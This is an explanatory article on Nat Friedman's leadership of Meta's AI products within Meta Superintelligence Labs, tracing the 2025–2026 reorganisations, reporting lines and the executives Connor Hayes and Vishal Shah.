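# Who leads Meta's AI assistant and app: Nat Friedman and the product side of Meta Superintelligence Labs

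## How Nat Friedman came to lead Meta's AI products

Meta AI is the general-purpose AI assistant of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use it in those apps, in its own app, on the web and through Meta's smart glasses. On 30 June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the assistant, the company's AI research and the teams that build its models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became head of the division. Nat Friedman, who had earlier run GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, took charge of the products.

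Zuckerberg set out these appointments in a staff memo that reporters obtained. The main evidence for the weeks before the memo comes from unnamed sources in the press, so it matters who reported each role and when.

### The assistant and its app in mid-2025

MacRumors (2025) reported the launch of the standalone Meta AI app on 29 April 2025, two months before the memo. Meta (2025) described the app as a first version, built around voice conversation. It ran on Llama 4, then Meta's newest language model. Users could talk or type to the assistant and ask it to search the web or make and edit images. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they could also switch on an experimental voice mode, in which the model produced speech directly instead of reading out a written reply. That mode could not access the web, and Meta warned of technical faults.

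Meta's main selling point for the assistant was what the company already knew about people. The assistant could remember facts that users told it and pick up others from context. In the United States and Canada, it also drew on users' Meta profiles and the posts they had liked or engaged with. The app also had a feed named Discover, where people could share their prompts and rework those of others. Nothing appeared there unless the user chose to post it.

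Meta also merged the assistant's app with Meta View, the companion app for its Ray-Ban Meta glasses, so people who already owned the glasses got the new app as an update. They could start a conversation on the glasses and continue it in the app or on the web, but not the other way round.

This meant that Meta AI reached users through both of Meta's business divisions. The first, the Family of Apps, includes Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and related services. It brings in nearly all of the company's revenue, about $47 billion in the last quarter of 2024 according to Steiner (2025), in *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’*. The second, Reality Labs, covers virtual reality, smart glasses and the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual worlds. Its devices include the Quest headsets and Orion, a prototype pair of augmented-reality glasses discussed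 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs*. Whoever ran the assistant therefore depended on the executives who ran the apps and the glasses.

Zuckerberg gave three figures for the assistant's monthly users in those months. In its first-quarter results of 30 April, Meta (2025) quoted him as saying it had "almost 1 billion monthly actives". At the shareholder meeting on 28 May he said it had 1 billion across the whole family of apps, as CNBC reported in NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*. In the memo of 30 June, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, he wrote "more than 1 billion". None of these figures is for the standalone app, which came out a day before the first figure and so can have added almost nothing to it.

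It is also unclear how many of the billion users meant to use an assistant. The news agency AFP pointed out in *Zuckerberg: Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* (The Star, 2025) that Meta had built the assistant into features of its apps, and that the total did not separate people who sought out the chatbot from people who came across it while doing something else. The number is good evidence of Meta's reach but much weaker evidence that people had chosen Meta AI over ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The assistant was also not yet a business in its own right, since at the same meeting Zuckerberg spoke of paid recommendations and a subscription for heavier use as later possibilities.

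The reviews were poor. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (2025), published on 15 August, described the app as inconsistent, "under-personalized" and late, released almost two and a half years after ChatGPT. The complaint about personalisation was especially awkward because Meta had advertised that feature. Friedman had been in the job for about six weeks when the review appeared, so it is best read as a description of what he inherited.

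### Friedman before Meta

Friedman, born in 1977, made software tools and worked as an investor before joining Meta. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, says Friedman started and sold two companies before GitHub. He founded both with the programmer Miguel de Icaza. Ximian, founded in 1999, made software for the Linux operating system, and Novell bought it in 2003. Xamarin, founded in 2011, sold tools for writing mobile apps, and Microsoft bought it in 2016. Friedman stayed at Microsoft, which made him chief executive of GitHub when it bought that company for $7.5 billion in 2018. Patel says he was there until 2021.

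GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, is the part of Friedman's record closest to the Meta job. According to the profile site YesPress, GitHub built Copilot with OpenAI and released it in June 2021, and GitHub grew from 28 million to 73 million developers under Friedman. With Copilot, GitHub put a language model trained by another organisation into software that programmers were already using. Meta AI posed a similar problem on a far larger scale, but its users were the general public and the models were Meta's own.

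Friedman left GitHub in November 2021 and turned to investing in AI companies, mostly alongside Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple and been a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator. The two ran AI Grant, a programme that gives young AI companies money and computing credits, and NFDG, a venture capital fund named after their initials. The fund's holdings included the AI search company Perplexity, the chatbot maker Character.AI and the data-centre operator CoreWeave, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025). In 2024 Gross also co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, with Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI.

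By then Friedman already had ties to Meta. In May 2024 Zuckerberg set up the Meta Advisory Group, a council of four outsiders who would meet Meta's management from time to time to advise on AI and other technology. *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke joins Meta advisory council* (CP24, 2024) lists the other members as Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, and the investor Charlie Songhurst. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that none of the four would be paid, according to NDTV. Friedman also knew Wang. He was a longtime investor in Scale AI and had co-hosted a security summit for the company in Utah in November 2023, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025).

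### The talks of June 2025

Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations that spring, Fortune wrote, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark scores for it. Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth, and had no "reasoning" model like those OpenAI, Google and others already offered. Zuckerberg responded by hiring from outside. The first big step was the deal for Wang, in which Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI.

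The Information first reported the following week, on 18 June, that Meta was in advanced talks to hire Friedman and Gross to help lead its AI work, and that it might buy out part of NFDG. Its reporters cited one person familiar with the discussions. They expected Gross to spend most of his time on AI products and Friedman to have a broader remit, with both men working closely with Zuckerberg and Wang. SiliconANGLE's *Meta targets former GitHub CEO Nat Friedman* (2025) relayed the story the same day.

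*Meta Hackquires a VC Fund*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, quotes more of the terms from The Information's report. Meta would buy a substantial portion of the fund's holdings, cashing out its limited partners, the outside investors. Meta would get minority stakes in the start-ups that NFDG had backed, possibly including Safe Superintelligence, but no control over them or access to their information. The price could exceed $1 billion.

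CNBC soon reported, and CTech repeated, that Meta had first tried to buy Safe Superintelligence outright and had then tried to recruit Gross after Sutskever refused. CNBC also said that Gross and Friedman would both work under Wang. Meta did not confirm this at the time. A spokesperson told CNBC only that the company would say more in the coming weeks about its superintelligence effort and the people joining it. On 28 June, a Bloomberg report on four people Meta had hired from OpenAI listed Friedman and Gross among the industry figures already on their way to Wang's group (Gurman and Wagner, 2025).

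Most of this proved correct. Zuckerberg confirmed Friedman's hiring in the memo of 30 June. The memo did not mention Gross, whose move became public on 3 July, when Sutskever announced that Gross had left Safe Superintelligence, as SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025) reported. Zuckerberg gave the AI products to Friedman, which differed from the expected split of duties, although Gross was reportedly going to work on them too.

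The fund deal is known only from press reports. In early July *The Wall Street Journal* described an offer to buy up to 49% of the fund from its limited partners at current book value, about four times what the fund had paid for its holdings. It also reported that NFDG would make no new investments. Siegler, who summarised the article, roughly estimated the price. The fund had $1.1 billion and had invested about half of it. If $500 million of investments had grown fourfold, they were worth $2 billion, and 49% of that is a little under $1 billion. That is close to The Information's figure, but it is an outsider's estimate from rounded numbers, and Meta had announced no price.

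### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg opened the memo by claiming that superintelligence was "coming into sight". The word usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, though Goldman pointed out that it has no agreed formal definition. Zuckerberg described Meta's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone".

MSL would combine "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" with a new lab for the next generation of models. The foundations teams built Llama, the product teams developed Meta AI, and FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) was Meta's long-standing research laboratory.

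Wang would "serve as our Chief AI Officer and lead MSL". Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* explained that this was a new post, separate from that of Yann LeCun, who remained chief AI scientist. Friedman had joined "to partner with Alex [Wang] to lead MSL" and would take charge of AI products and applied research, but Zuckerberg gave him no title. Zuckerberg cited Friedman's year on the advisory group as a reason to think he already understood Meta's plans.

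Zuckerberg also said in the announcement, "Nat will work with Connor to define his role going forward." Connor Hayes already led Meta's generative AI products. "His" could refer to either Friedman or Hayes, but in both cases Zuckerberg had announced the appointment before settling how the product side would work.

The rest of the memo was mostly about models. Zuckerberg named eleven other recruits, seven from OpenAI, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and the voice start-up Sesame. He described their work in areas such as training, reasoning, image generation and speech, and presented none of them as a manager of consumer products. He also said that work would continue on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, the planned successors to the models that powered Meta AI, while a small new group tried to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". So Friedman took charge of an assistant that ran on a disappointing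 family of models, and people outside the product teams would largely determine how soon it got a better one.

News outlets read the memo differently on whether Friedman and Wang led the division together. Fortune wrote in its summary that the two co-led MSL. This reading comes from the phrase "partner with Alex to lead MSL", which on its own does describe two people leading one organisation. Capital Brief's *Meta's Zuckerberg launches 'superintelligence labs' unit*, which followed Bloomberg's report, put Wang at the head of the group and described Friedman as a partner in leading it. Entrepreneur did much the same, and kept the word "partner" in quotation marks.

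The second reading fits the evidence better. Zuckerberg wrote that Wang would lead MSL, without naming a partner in that sentence, and gave him a title that covered all of Meta's AI. Friedman's share of the leadership covered a defined area, products and applied research. CNBC had also reported before the memo that Friedman would answer to Wang. A smaller reason for caution about "co-led" is that Fortune disclosed using generative AI for the first draft of its summary, which an editor then checked. Goldman, in her own Fortune article on the day of the memo, stayed close to Zuckerberg's wording and described Wang as the person Meta had chosen to lead all of its AI efforts.

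Friedman announced the move on social media that week without mentioning his rank. TBPN Digest's *Nat Friedman officially joins Meta to build AI products for billions* (2025) paraphrased his description of the job as making AI products that billions of people love to use. Meta already reported having billions of users. Friedman's formal role became clearer in August 2025, when Meta split MSL into four groups and put him in charge of one.

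## What the Products and Applied Research group does and whom it answers to

Products and Applied Research (PAR) is the group inside MSL that turns Meta's models and research into products, including the Meta AI assistant. Wang set it up in a staff memo on 19 August 2025, seven weeks after Zuckerberg announced MSL. In the memo, Wang split MSL into four groups and put Friedman in charge of PAR.

Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) described the memo on the day Wang sent it, and Business Insider published its text. Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the contents, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025). But the restructuring is not in doubt. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field) quotes the memo, which The Verge had seen, and a public post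 in which Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the changes "mundane".

### The four groups

Wang wanted MSL to focus on research, products and infrastructure. The table below lists the group heads given in Bloomberg's account of the memo, as summarised in ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* and Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*.

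| Group | Work | Head |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab ("to be determined") | Trains Meta's largest models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Does longer-term research and supplies ideas to TBD Lab | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun leading fundamental research |
| PAR | Turns models and research into products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Builds computing clusters, data systems and developer tools | Aparna Ramani |

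Accounts differ on Amir Frenkel's role. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) lists him as joint head of MSL Infra, while Capital Brief says he works on strategic projects and reports to Wang. All the accounts name Friedman as head of PAR.

FAIR would pass promising ideas to TBD Lab, which would use them in its large training runs, and PAR would build products with the resulting models. Friedman therefore ran the products but not the models that largely determined their quality. His lack of control over the models mattered in August 2025 because Meta was about to abandon Behemoth, the delayed largest version of Llama 4, after disappointing tests, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by Capital Brief. Llama stayed in Meta AI until April 2026, when Muse Spark, MSL's first model, replaced it.

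### The teams that moved into PAR

Wang assigned PAR the teams that had worked on six "pillars" of an organisation called AI Tech: Assistant, Voice, Media, Trust, Embodiment and Developer. The names give only a rough idea of the work. Assistant and Voice match the main features of the Meta AI app. Three others probably cover image and video generation (Media), product safety (Trust) and tools for outside programmers (Developer). Embodiment could refer to AI in physical devices or to animated characters.

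PAR also stood to gain people from AGI Foundations, which Meta had created in May 2025 to continue developing Llama and which Wang now dissolved. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person across most tasks.) According to Glover, its members would move to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and the memo did not mention TBD Lab as a destination. So some of the people who had built Meta's disappointing models would likely work on its products, while a mostly new team built the next models.

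Wang put applied research in the same group as products to "bring our product-focused research efforts closer to product development", according to the memo Field quotes. The app's experimental voice mode shows why this might help. Direct speech was a research problem, while the lack of web access was a product problem. If the speech researchers and the people building the app belonged to different organisations, someone would have to negotiate over which problem to fix first, whereas in PAR Friedman could decide. Wang conceded that reorganisations were disruptive but expected this one to get Meta to superintelligence faster.

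PAR was responsible for more than the assistant. Bloomberg, in a description reproduced by ETCentric, said the group would make both consumer and business products from the other groups' technology. Glover mentions only consumer products. The difference became important a year later, when Meta set up a separate organisation to sell AI to businesses.

Goldman argued that the purpose of the reorganisation was products. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising in its apps, and in Goldman's view better AI was mainly a way to keep people using them. If so, PAR would have to justify the spending. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed and told Goldman that Meta was set on building the most powerful models, "period". Meta could have both aims, but its decisions over the following months fit Proulx's view somewhat better, because it protected the group that trained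 models when it cut the others.

Friedman also took over a product organisation that was losing managers. Connor Hayes, its previous head, had already moved to Threads, Meta's rival to X. Capital Brief wrote that Loredana Crisan, who had run Messenger before joining the generative AI group, was leaving for the design software company Figma. Chaya Nayak, the director of product management for generative AI, left for OpenAI, according to Field.

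Replacing them from outside was difficult because Meta paused hiring across MSL at about the same time. A second memo seen by The Verge made an exception for "business critical roles", which Wang's staff would consider case by case each week. According to Glover's summary, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the freeze also covered transfers from elsewhere in Meta and that Wang had to approve any exception personally. Friedman, the group's nominal head, therefore could not freely add people to it. Meta described the pause as ordinary budget planning.

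### Friedman, Wang and Zuckerberg

Under the August structure, Friedman reported to Wang, and Wang reported to Zuckerberg. Goldman wrote that all four group leaders, including Friedman, would report to Wang. Glover reached the same conclusion and found it "interesting" because Meta had originally presented Friedman as leading MSL alongside Wang. In June, Zuckerberg had said that Friedman would "partner with Alex to lead MSL".

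The change may have been smaller than that contrast suggests, since the June memo had already named only Wang as head of the division. The August memo made the arrangement explicit, so "partner" could no longer be read to mean that the two were equals.

The Information's chart of MSL's leadership is an exception among later sources. The version updated on 23 January 2026 still describes the division as "co-led" by Wang and Friedman. According to the same page, Wang reports to Zuckerberg, and nearly 30 of the more than 60 people on the chart report directly to Wang. "Co-led" might reflect Friedman's seniority or simply repeat the language of June 2025. It is weak evidence that Friedman had stopped answering to Wang, particularly since it was Wang who announced MSL's new structure and job cuts.

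### Daniel Gross's role

Early reports differed on whether Friedman ran PAR alone. *The New York Times*, citing two people who knew of the plans, reported that Friedman and his investment partner, Daniel Gross, would lead development of new AI features in the group. Bloomberg, which had the memo, named only Friedman, as did Goldman and Glover.

Gross's job title explains part of the disagreement. In January 2026 The Information listed Gross as a vice president of product, so the *Times* was probably right that Gross worked on products. But Gross had reported to Wang, not to Friedman, according to a longer extract from the same article that the newsletter writer Parekh reproduced in *AI*, so Gross was probably not simply Friedman's deputy. The memo, as reporters described it, did not make Gross a joint head of PAR either. Most likely, Gross was a senior product executive who worked closely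 with Friedman but reported to Wang.

It did not last long. In mid-January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, an initiative to build the data centres and secure the power that Meta's AI would need. Santosh Janardhan, the head of global infrastructure, would continue to design, build and run the data centres. Gross would lead a new group for "long-term capacity strategy, supplier partnerships, industry analysis, planning, and business modeling", according to a Zuckerberg post quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative for its data center*. According to Fortune (2026), this meant working out how much computing power Meta would need years ahead, where to build it and how to obtain scarce chips and energy.

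Gross and Janardhan both began reporting directly to Zuckerberg. Gross had no direct reports at that point and was recruiting people with backgrounds in supply chains, commodities, energy and prediction markets. The change left Friedman, but not Gross, with a known role in AI products. It also put Gross one reporting level closer to Zuckerberg than the August memo had put Friedman.

### The job cuts of October 2025

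Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL on 22 October 2025, two months after Wang's reorganisation. Axios first reported the cuts, and Meta confirmed them. In a memo to staff, Wang argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Meta encouraged the people who lost their jobs to apply for others at the company.

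PAR lost staff in the layoffs. Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure. TBD Lab kept all its staff, and Meta continued hiring for it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) also reported that the layoffs affected three of the four groups.

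The 600 job cuts were spread across all three groups, so that number is only an upper limit for PAR. RTÉ put MSL's size at several thousand roles. If that meant 3,000 to 5,000, the division lost 12% to 20% of them. TBD Lab had only "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, so exempting it saved few jobs, but the exemption indicates which work Meta was least willing to interrupt.

Wang's explanation is plausible for an organisation that had grown quickly and had just absorbed several older teams. It is also the explanation a company would prefer to give, and it leaves open whether Meta thought the product teams were too large or were working on the wrong things. Five days later, Meta moved the metaverse executive Vishal Shah into MSL to lead AI product under Friedman. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) presents the move as a sign that the company was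 still working out how to structure its teams. The move also confirms that Friedman remained in charge of AI products after the cuts.

### New organisations in 2026

Meta added three more teams to its AI work between March and September 2026. None of the reports about these teams names Friedman as the person they answer to.

Products and Applied Research is separate from the similarly named Applied AI Engineering, which Meta created in March. Maher Saba, a former vice president in Reality Labs, leads Applied AI Engineering and reports to Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, which drew on a memo obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*. Applied AI Engineering is therefore outside both Friedman's group and Wang's division.

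Saba's organisation has one team for interfaces and tools and another for tasks, data collection and evaluations. Together they would build what Saba called a "data engine" to improve Meta's models faster. Such a system collects examples of tasks, tests how well a model performs them and uses the results to train the next version. This work is closer to supplying TBD Lab than to designing an app, although better models would eventually help PAR too.

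The organisation also had up to 50 employees for each manager, a ratio that *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) treated as extreme even among companies with few layers of management. Saba had first asked for volunteers. By 9 April, Meta was forcing top software engineers from across the company to transfer as part of a reorganisation ahead of layoffs, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). "Applied AI" at Meta could now mean working for Bosworth on training data or for Friedman on products.

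Dreamer's work was much closer to Friedman's area. The start-up let people describe an AI agent in everyday language and then built it for them. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as managing email or planning a trip, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. In March 2026, only about a month after Dreamer released a test version, Meta hired the start-up's whole team, including the co-founders David Singleton and Hugo Barra, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* suggested that Meta chose this form of deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, but that it mainly wanted the people.

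Friedman had a part in the deal. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents*, Dreamer's team wrote that they had shown the product to Zuckerberg and Friedman "earlier this year" and that everyone shared a vision of the future. They also credited Wang with helping them from the beginning. Wang announced the hires internally on 23 March and said they would join MSL and work on agents, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026).

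Bloomberg described the Dreamer team as joining MSL under Wang. PAR was also part of MSL, so the team could have reported to Friedman, to Wang or to another of Wang's managers. The team's work on consumer agents would fit PAR's remit well, and Friedman's presence at the demonstration is consistent with the team being in PAR, but neither fact is evidence of a reporting line.

On 28 September 2026, Meta launched Meta Enterprise Platform and named Chirantan "CJ" Desai, previously chief executive of the database company MongoDB, as its Chief Enterprise Platform Officer (Meta, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Who is Chirantan Desai?* (2026), he reports directly to Zuckerberg, so he does not answer to Wang or Friedman.

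Desai's job is to bring Meta's AI to businesses and developers. *Next major pillar* (Dina, 2026) reported that the platform will sell them the company's AI tools and Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched earlier in September. This work overlaps with PAR's August 2025 remit, which covered business products and included the Developer teams. PAR could still build products that Desai's organisation sells. But Friedman's group was no longer the obvious place for everything Meta made with its models, and Desai had a more direct route to Zuckerberg than the head of PAR had in the August structure.

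### Friedman's latest confirmed position

The most recent dated source for Friedman's role is The Information's leadership chart of 23 January 2026, which describes him as co-leader of MSL. By then, other senior staff had left the division. LeCun had left to found a start-up, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former head of generative AI, had become chief technology officer of Airbnb, according to Parekh's extract.

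Dreamer's post in March 2026 is the latest dated mention of Friedman at Meta. It refers to a meeting earlier that year and does not give Friedman's job. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) described Wang as Meta's chief AI officer on 17 October. This confirms that Wang held the post above PAR at that time, but not whether Friedman still ran the group. The lack of later confirmation is not evidence that Friedman had left.

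## The executives under Friedman: Connor Hayes and Vishal Shah

Two executives held the senior product job for Meta AI under Friedman. Connor Hayes already had it when Friedman arrived and soon left to run Threads. Vishal Shah came from Meta's metaverse business in November 2025. The best sources on Hayes are two Axios articles based on staff memos, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* and *Meta names Connor Hayes head of Threads*. The best sources on Shah are Business Insider's *Meta CTO tells staff how the metaverse unit is reshuffling*, also based on memos, and a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Ex-Metaverse Vice President Vishal Shah Gets Key AI Role*. Shah's start date comes from Android Central's *Meta Horizon OS gets top-level firepower to combat Android XR*.

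| Date | Executive | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Hayes | Vice president of product for generative AI | Axios |
| 27 May 2025 | Hayes | Head of the new AI products team | Axios |
| 17 July 2025 | Hayes | Named head of Threads, to start by mid-September | Axios |
| Until 2021 | Shah | Head of product management at Instagram | NDTV |
| 2021 to October 2025 | Shah | Vice president of Metaverse | NDTV |
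| 27 October 2025 | Shah | Named vice president of AI products | Business Insider |
| 3 November 2025 | Shah | Start date in the new job | Android Central |

### Hayes and the split of May 2025

Hayes joined Facebook in 2011 and held product jobs across the company and at Instagram. He was on the team that built the first version of Threads, which launched in 2023, and then became vice president of product for generative AI. He had held that post for more than two years by July 2025, according to Business Today's *Meta appoints Connor Hayes as new head of Threads* (2025), so he must have moved to AI by mid-2023. Only Shah came to the job from Reality Labs, though the two men's careers are easy to confuse because they had similar titles a few months apart.

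On 27 May 2025 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, told staff that he was dividing the company's AI work between two teams. Hayes would head an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio (a tool for making custom chatbots) and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, which took on the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed separate, apart from one multimedia team that moved into AGI Foundations. Meta cut no jobs and lost no executives in the change. Axios noted that the company had already reshuffled its AI teams in 2023 with the same aim of speeding them up.

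Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organisation "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Hayes depended most on AGI Foundations, which controlled the models and voice work behind his products. Friedman later depended on TBD Lab in much the same way, although he had the Voice and Media teams in his own group.

Cox's structure lasted 34 days before Zuckerberg put both teams into MSL. The change also took Cox out of Hayes's reporting line. Cox had overseen generative AI until then, but Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to the Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta said Cox was still heavily involved in its wider AI efforts, including the recommendation systems.

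Hayes's position was now uncertain. In *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*, Zuckerberg did not make clear whether the role still to be defined was Friedman's or Hayes's. The wording slightly suggests it was Friedman's, because the sentence after the ambiguous "his role" begins "He ran GitHub", which refers to Friedman. But Hayes had a new job 17 days later, which suggests the role was his.

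Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that job on 17 July. He had overseen Threads since it began and told staff that the app, which by then had more than 350 million monthly users, needed "a dedicated app lead". Hayes would start by mid-September and report to Mosseri. The quoted parts of Mosseri's announcement don't mention Friedman or MSL, and Hayes was an obvious candidate because he had helped to build Threads. The timing suggests that the move was related to Friedman's arrival, but there is no direct evidence that Meta pushed Hayes out or that he asked to leave.

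Hayes and Friedman therefore overlapped for at most eleven weeks, and for most of that time Hayes knew he was leaving.

### Between Hayes and Shah

None of the reports on the two appointments names the person who ran the assistant and its app after Hayes left. The gap was at least seven weeks if Hayes stayed until mid-September, and more than fifteen if he handed over his work as soon as Mosseri announced the move.

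Formally, Friedman led the assistant, because Wang put the Assistant team in PAR on 19 August. It is less clear whether he had a deputy for the app. Of the plausible candidates, Loredana Crisan and Chaya Nayak, both senior in generative AI products, were leaving Meta, and Wang had not put Al-Dahle in charge of any team, according to the Financial Times. Daniel Gross reportedly worked on AI products, but no report names him as head of the assistant.

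Friedman may have done much of the job himself. Asian Voice's *Vishal Shah's appointment pointing towards an AI push* (2025) reported that Friedman oversaw the launch of Vibes, Meta's AI video service, and brokered a deal for image-generation technology to speed it up. That is unusually close involvement for the head of a large group, but a product manager below him could still have run the app from day to day.

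### Shah's career and appointment

Shah studied engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a software engineer and in digital marketing before he joined Meta in 2015, according to Priya's *Vishal Shah* (2025). He started at Instagram and rose to run its product work. In 2021, the year Facebook renamed itself Meta, he became vice president of Metaverse, a job he held for four years.

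Some coverage overstated Shah's job. Road to VR's *Meta Reportedly Reshapes Metaverse Division Amid Leadership Shifts* said he had led Reality Labs, and Priya made the same mistake. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, ran Reality Labs. Shah led only Metaverse, one of its two main groups, according to UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs Restructure Separates Horizon OS From "Metaverse"*. His group made the Quest headsets, their operating system Horizon OS, and Meta's own virtual-reality software such as Horizon Worlds. The other group, Wearables, made the Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses and researched augmented-reality glasses.

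Shah had spent four years in the same division as the glasses team but had not run the team. This matters for Meta AI because the glasses were one of the main ways people used it.

He already promoted AI within his own group. In a message titled "Metaverse AI4P: Think 5X, not 5%" ("AI4P" stood for "AI for Productivity"), he told employees to use AI to work five times faster, according to 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. But the message was about how his programmers worked. The products he knew best were a photo and video app and virtual reality, and he had not run an AI assistant before.

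Meta told staff about Shah's move on 27 October 2025, five days after the job cuts in MSL. The Financial Times reported it first, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the new role to Reuters but declined to discuss details. Business Insider saw Shah's memo, in which he gave his title as vice president of AI products in PAR and said he would report directly to Friedman. Reuters described the job as heading product management for AI products.

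Road to VR also called Friedman the head of MSL, but Wang held that post. Business Insider more carefully called Friedman "one of MSL's leaders". Shah was in fact three levels below Zuckerberg, because he answered to Friedman, who answered to Wang.

Shah's title closely resembled Hayes's former one, but his job was slightly different. Hayes had been the most senior executive working only on AI products until Friedman took over that area. Shah joined a group that Friedman already led, and in their memos his colleagues emphasized his work with the rest of Meta at least as much as the assistant.

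### "Product and cross-company integrations"

Bosworth, Shah and Friedman each wrote a memo about the change. Bosworth told Reality Labs that Shah would be "leading product and cross-company integrations on the Products and Applied Research Team". He added that Shah would "oversee the integration of personal superintelligence with FoA and RL's portfolio" (FoA is Meta's Family of Apps and RL is Reality Labs).

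This describes two kinds of work. "Product" most naturally means what PAR itself made, above all the assistant and its own app. Shah could presumably decide which features to build for these and in what order, as long as Friedman agreed. "Cross-company integrations" meant getting Meta's AI into apps and devices that other executives ran, where Shah had much less control.

Friedman's memo fits this reading. In passages that Priya quotes from the Financial Times, he wrote, "We can’t just be an AI team; we need to be an AI company", and described Shah as "critical in leading the collaboration model, integrating teams, and ensuring scaled success". Shah planned to stay "very involved in building bridges" between MSL and Reality Labs. Both men describe coordination, and neither is quoted as saying that Shah would take over any staff or budget from the apps or the glasses.

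Mosseri said that in Hayes's new job, every product manager, engineer, designer, data scientist and user researcher working on Threads would report up through him. The app's data engineers were an exception. Hayes could therefore decide on a feature and assign people to build it. Nobody announced a similar arrangement for Shah at Instagram or WhatsApp.

Suppose Shah wanted to make the assistant more prominent in Instagram's private messages. PAR could design the feature and supply the AI, but Instagram's teams would have to fit it into their app, and Mosseri could object that it got in the way of people talking to their friends. Shah could then appeal to Friedman, and Friedman to Wang, but neither ran Instagram. Zuckerberg was the first person above Shah with authority over both PAR and Instagram. The same was true of WhatsApp, and of the glasses, where Shah would have to reach agreement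 with Bosworth's organisation.

This was simpler before June 2025, at least on paper, because Cox was both chief product officer and responsible for generative AI. When Zuckerberg moved AI into its own division, he gave it more independence but separated it from the executives whose apps carried it to users. Meta then needed someone to connect the two, and Shah was a sensible choice. He had worked at Instagram for six years and in Reality Labs for four, so he knew many of the people he would have to persuade. Bosworth cited Shah's experience with Reality Labs as a reason to expect faster progress.

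Shah had some leverage in these negotiations. Zuckerberg had made AI the company's priority, and an app chief who refused to cooperate would have had to explain why. Bosworth, who controlled one of the two businesses involved, also openly told his own staff that he welcomed the arrangement. Even so, the decisions Shah had to share probably affected more people than those he could make within PAR, because nearly all of the billion monthly users Zuckerberg claimed in mid-2025 had come to Meta AI through the other apps.

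### Later reports on Hayes, Shah and other AI executives

Hayes was still running Threads when Heath interviewed him for *Threads wants to be the app you can't wait to open*, probably at the end of 2025. Threads had reached 400 million users and was the year's second most downloaded iPhone app, after ChatGPT. The interview is the latest clear evidence of Hayes's position, so his role during 2026 is unconfirmed.

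The latest mention of Shah is in Business Insider's *A Top Metaverse Exec Quietly Left Four Months Ago* (June 2026). The executive in the headline is Gabriel Aul, who succeeded Shah as head of the metaverse group and announced his retirement in February. The article mentions Shah only to report that he had left the group in the October 2025 reorganisation for "a top position inside Meta’s superintelligence effort". This describes his move in 2025, so it is weak evidence that he still had the same title in June 2026.

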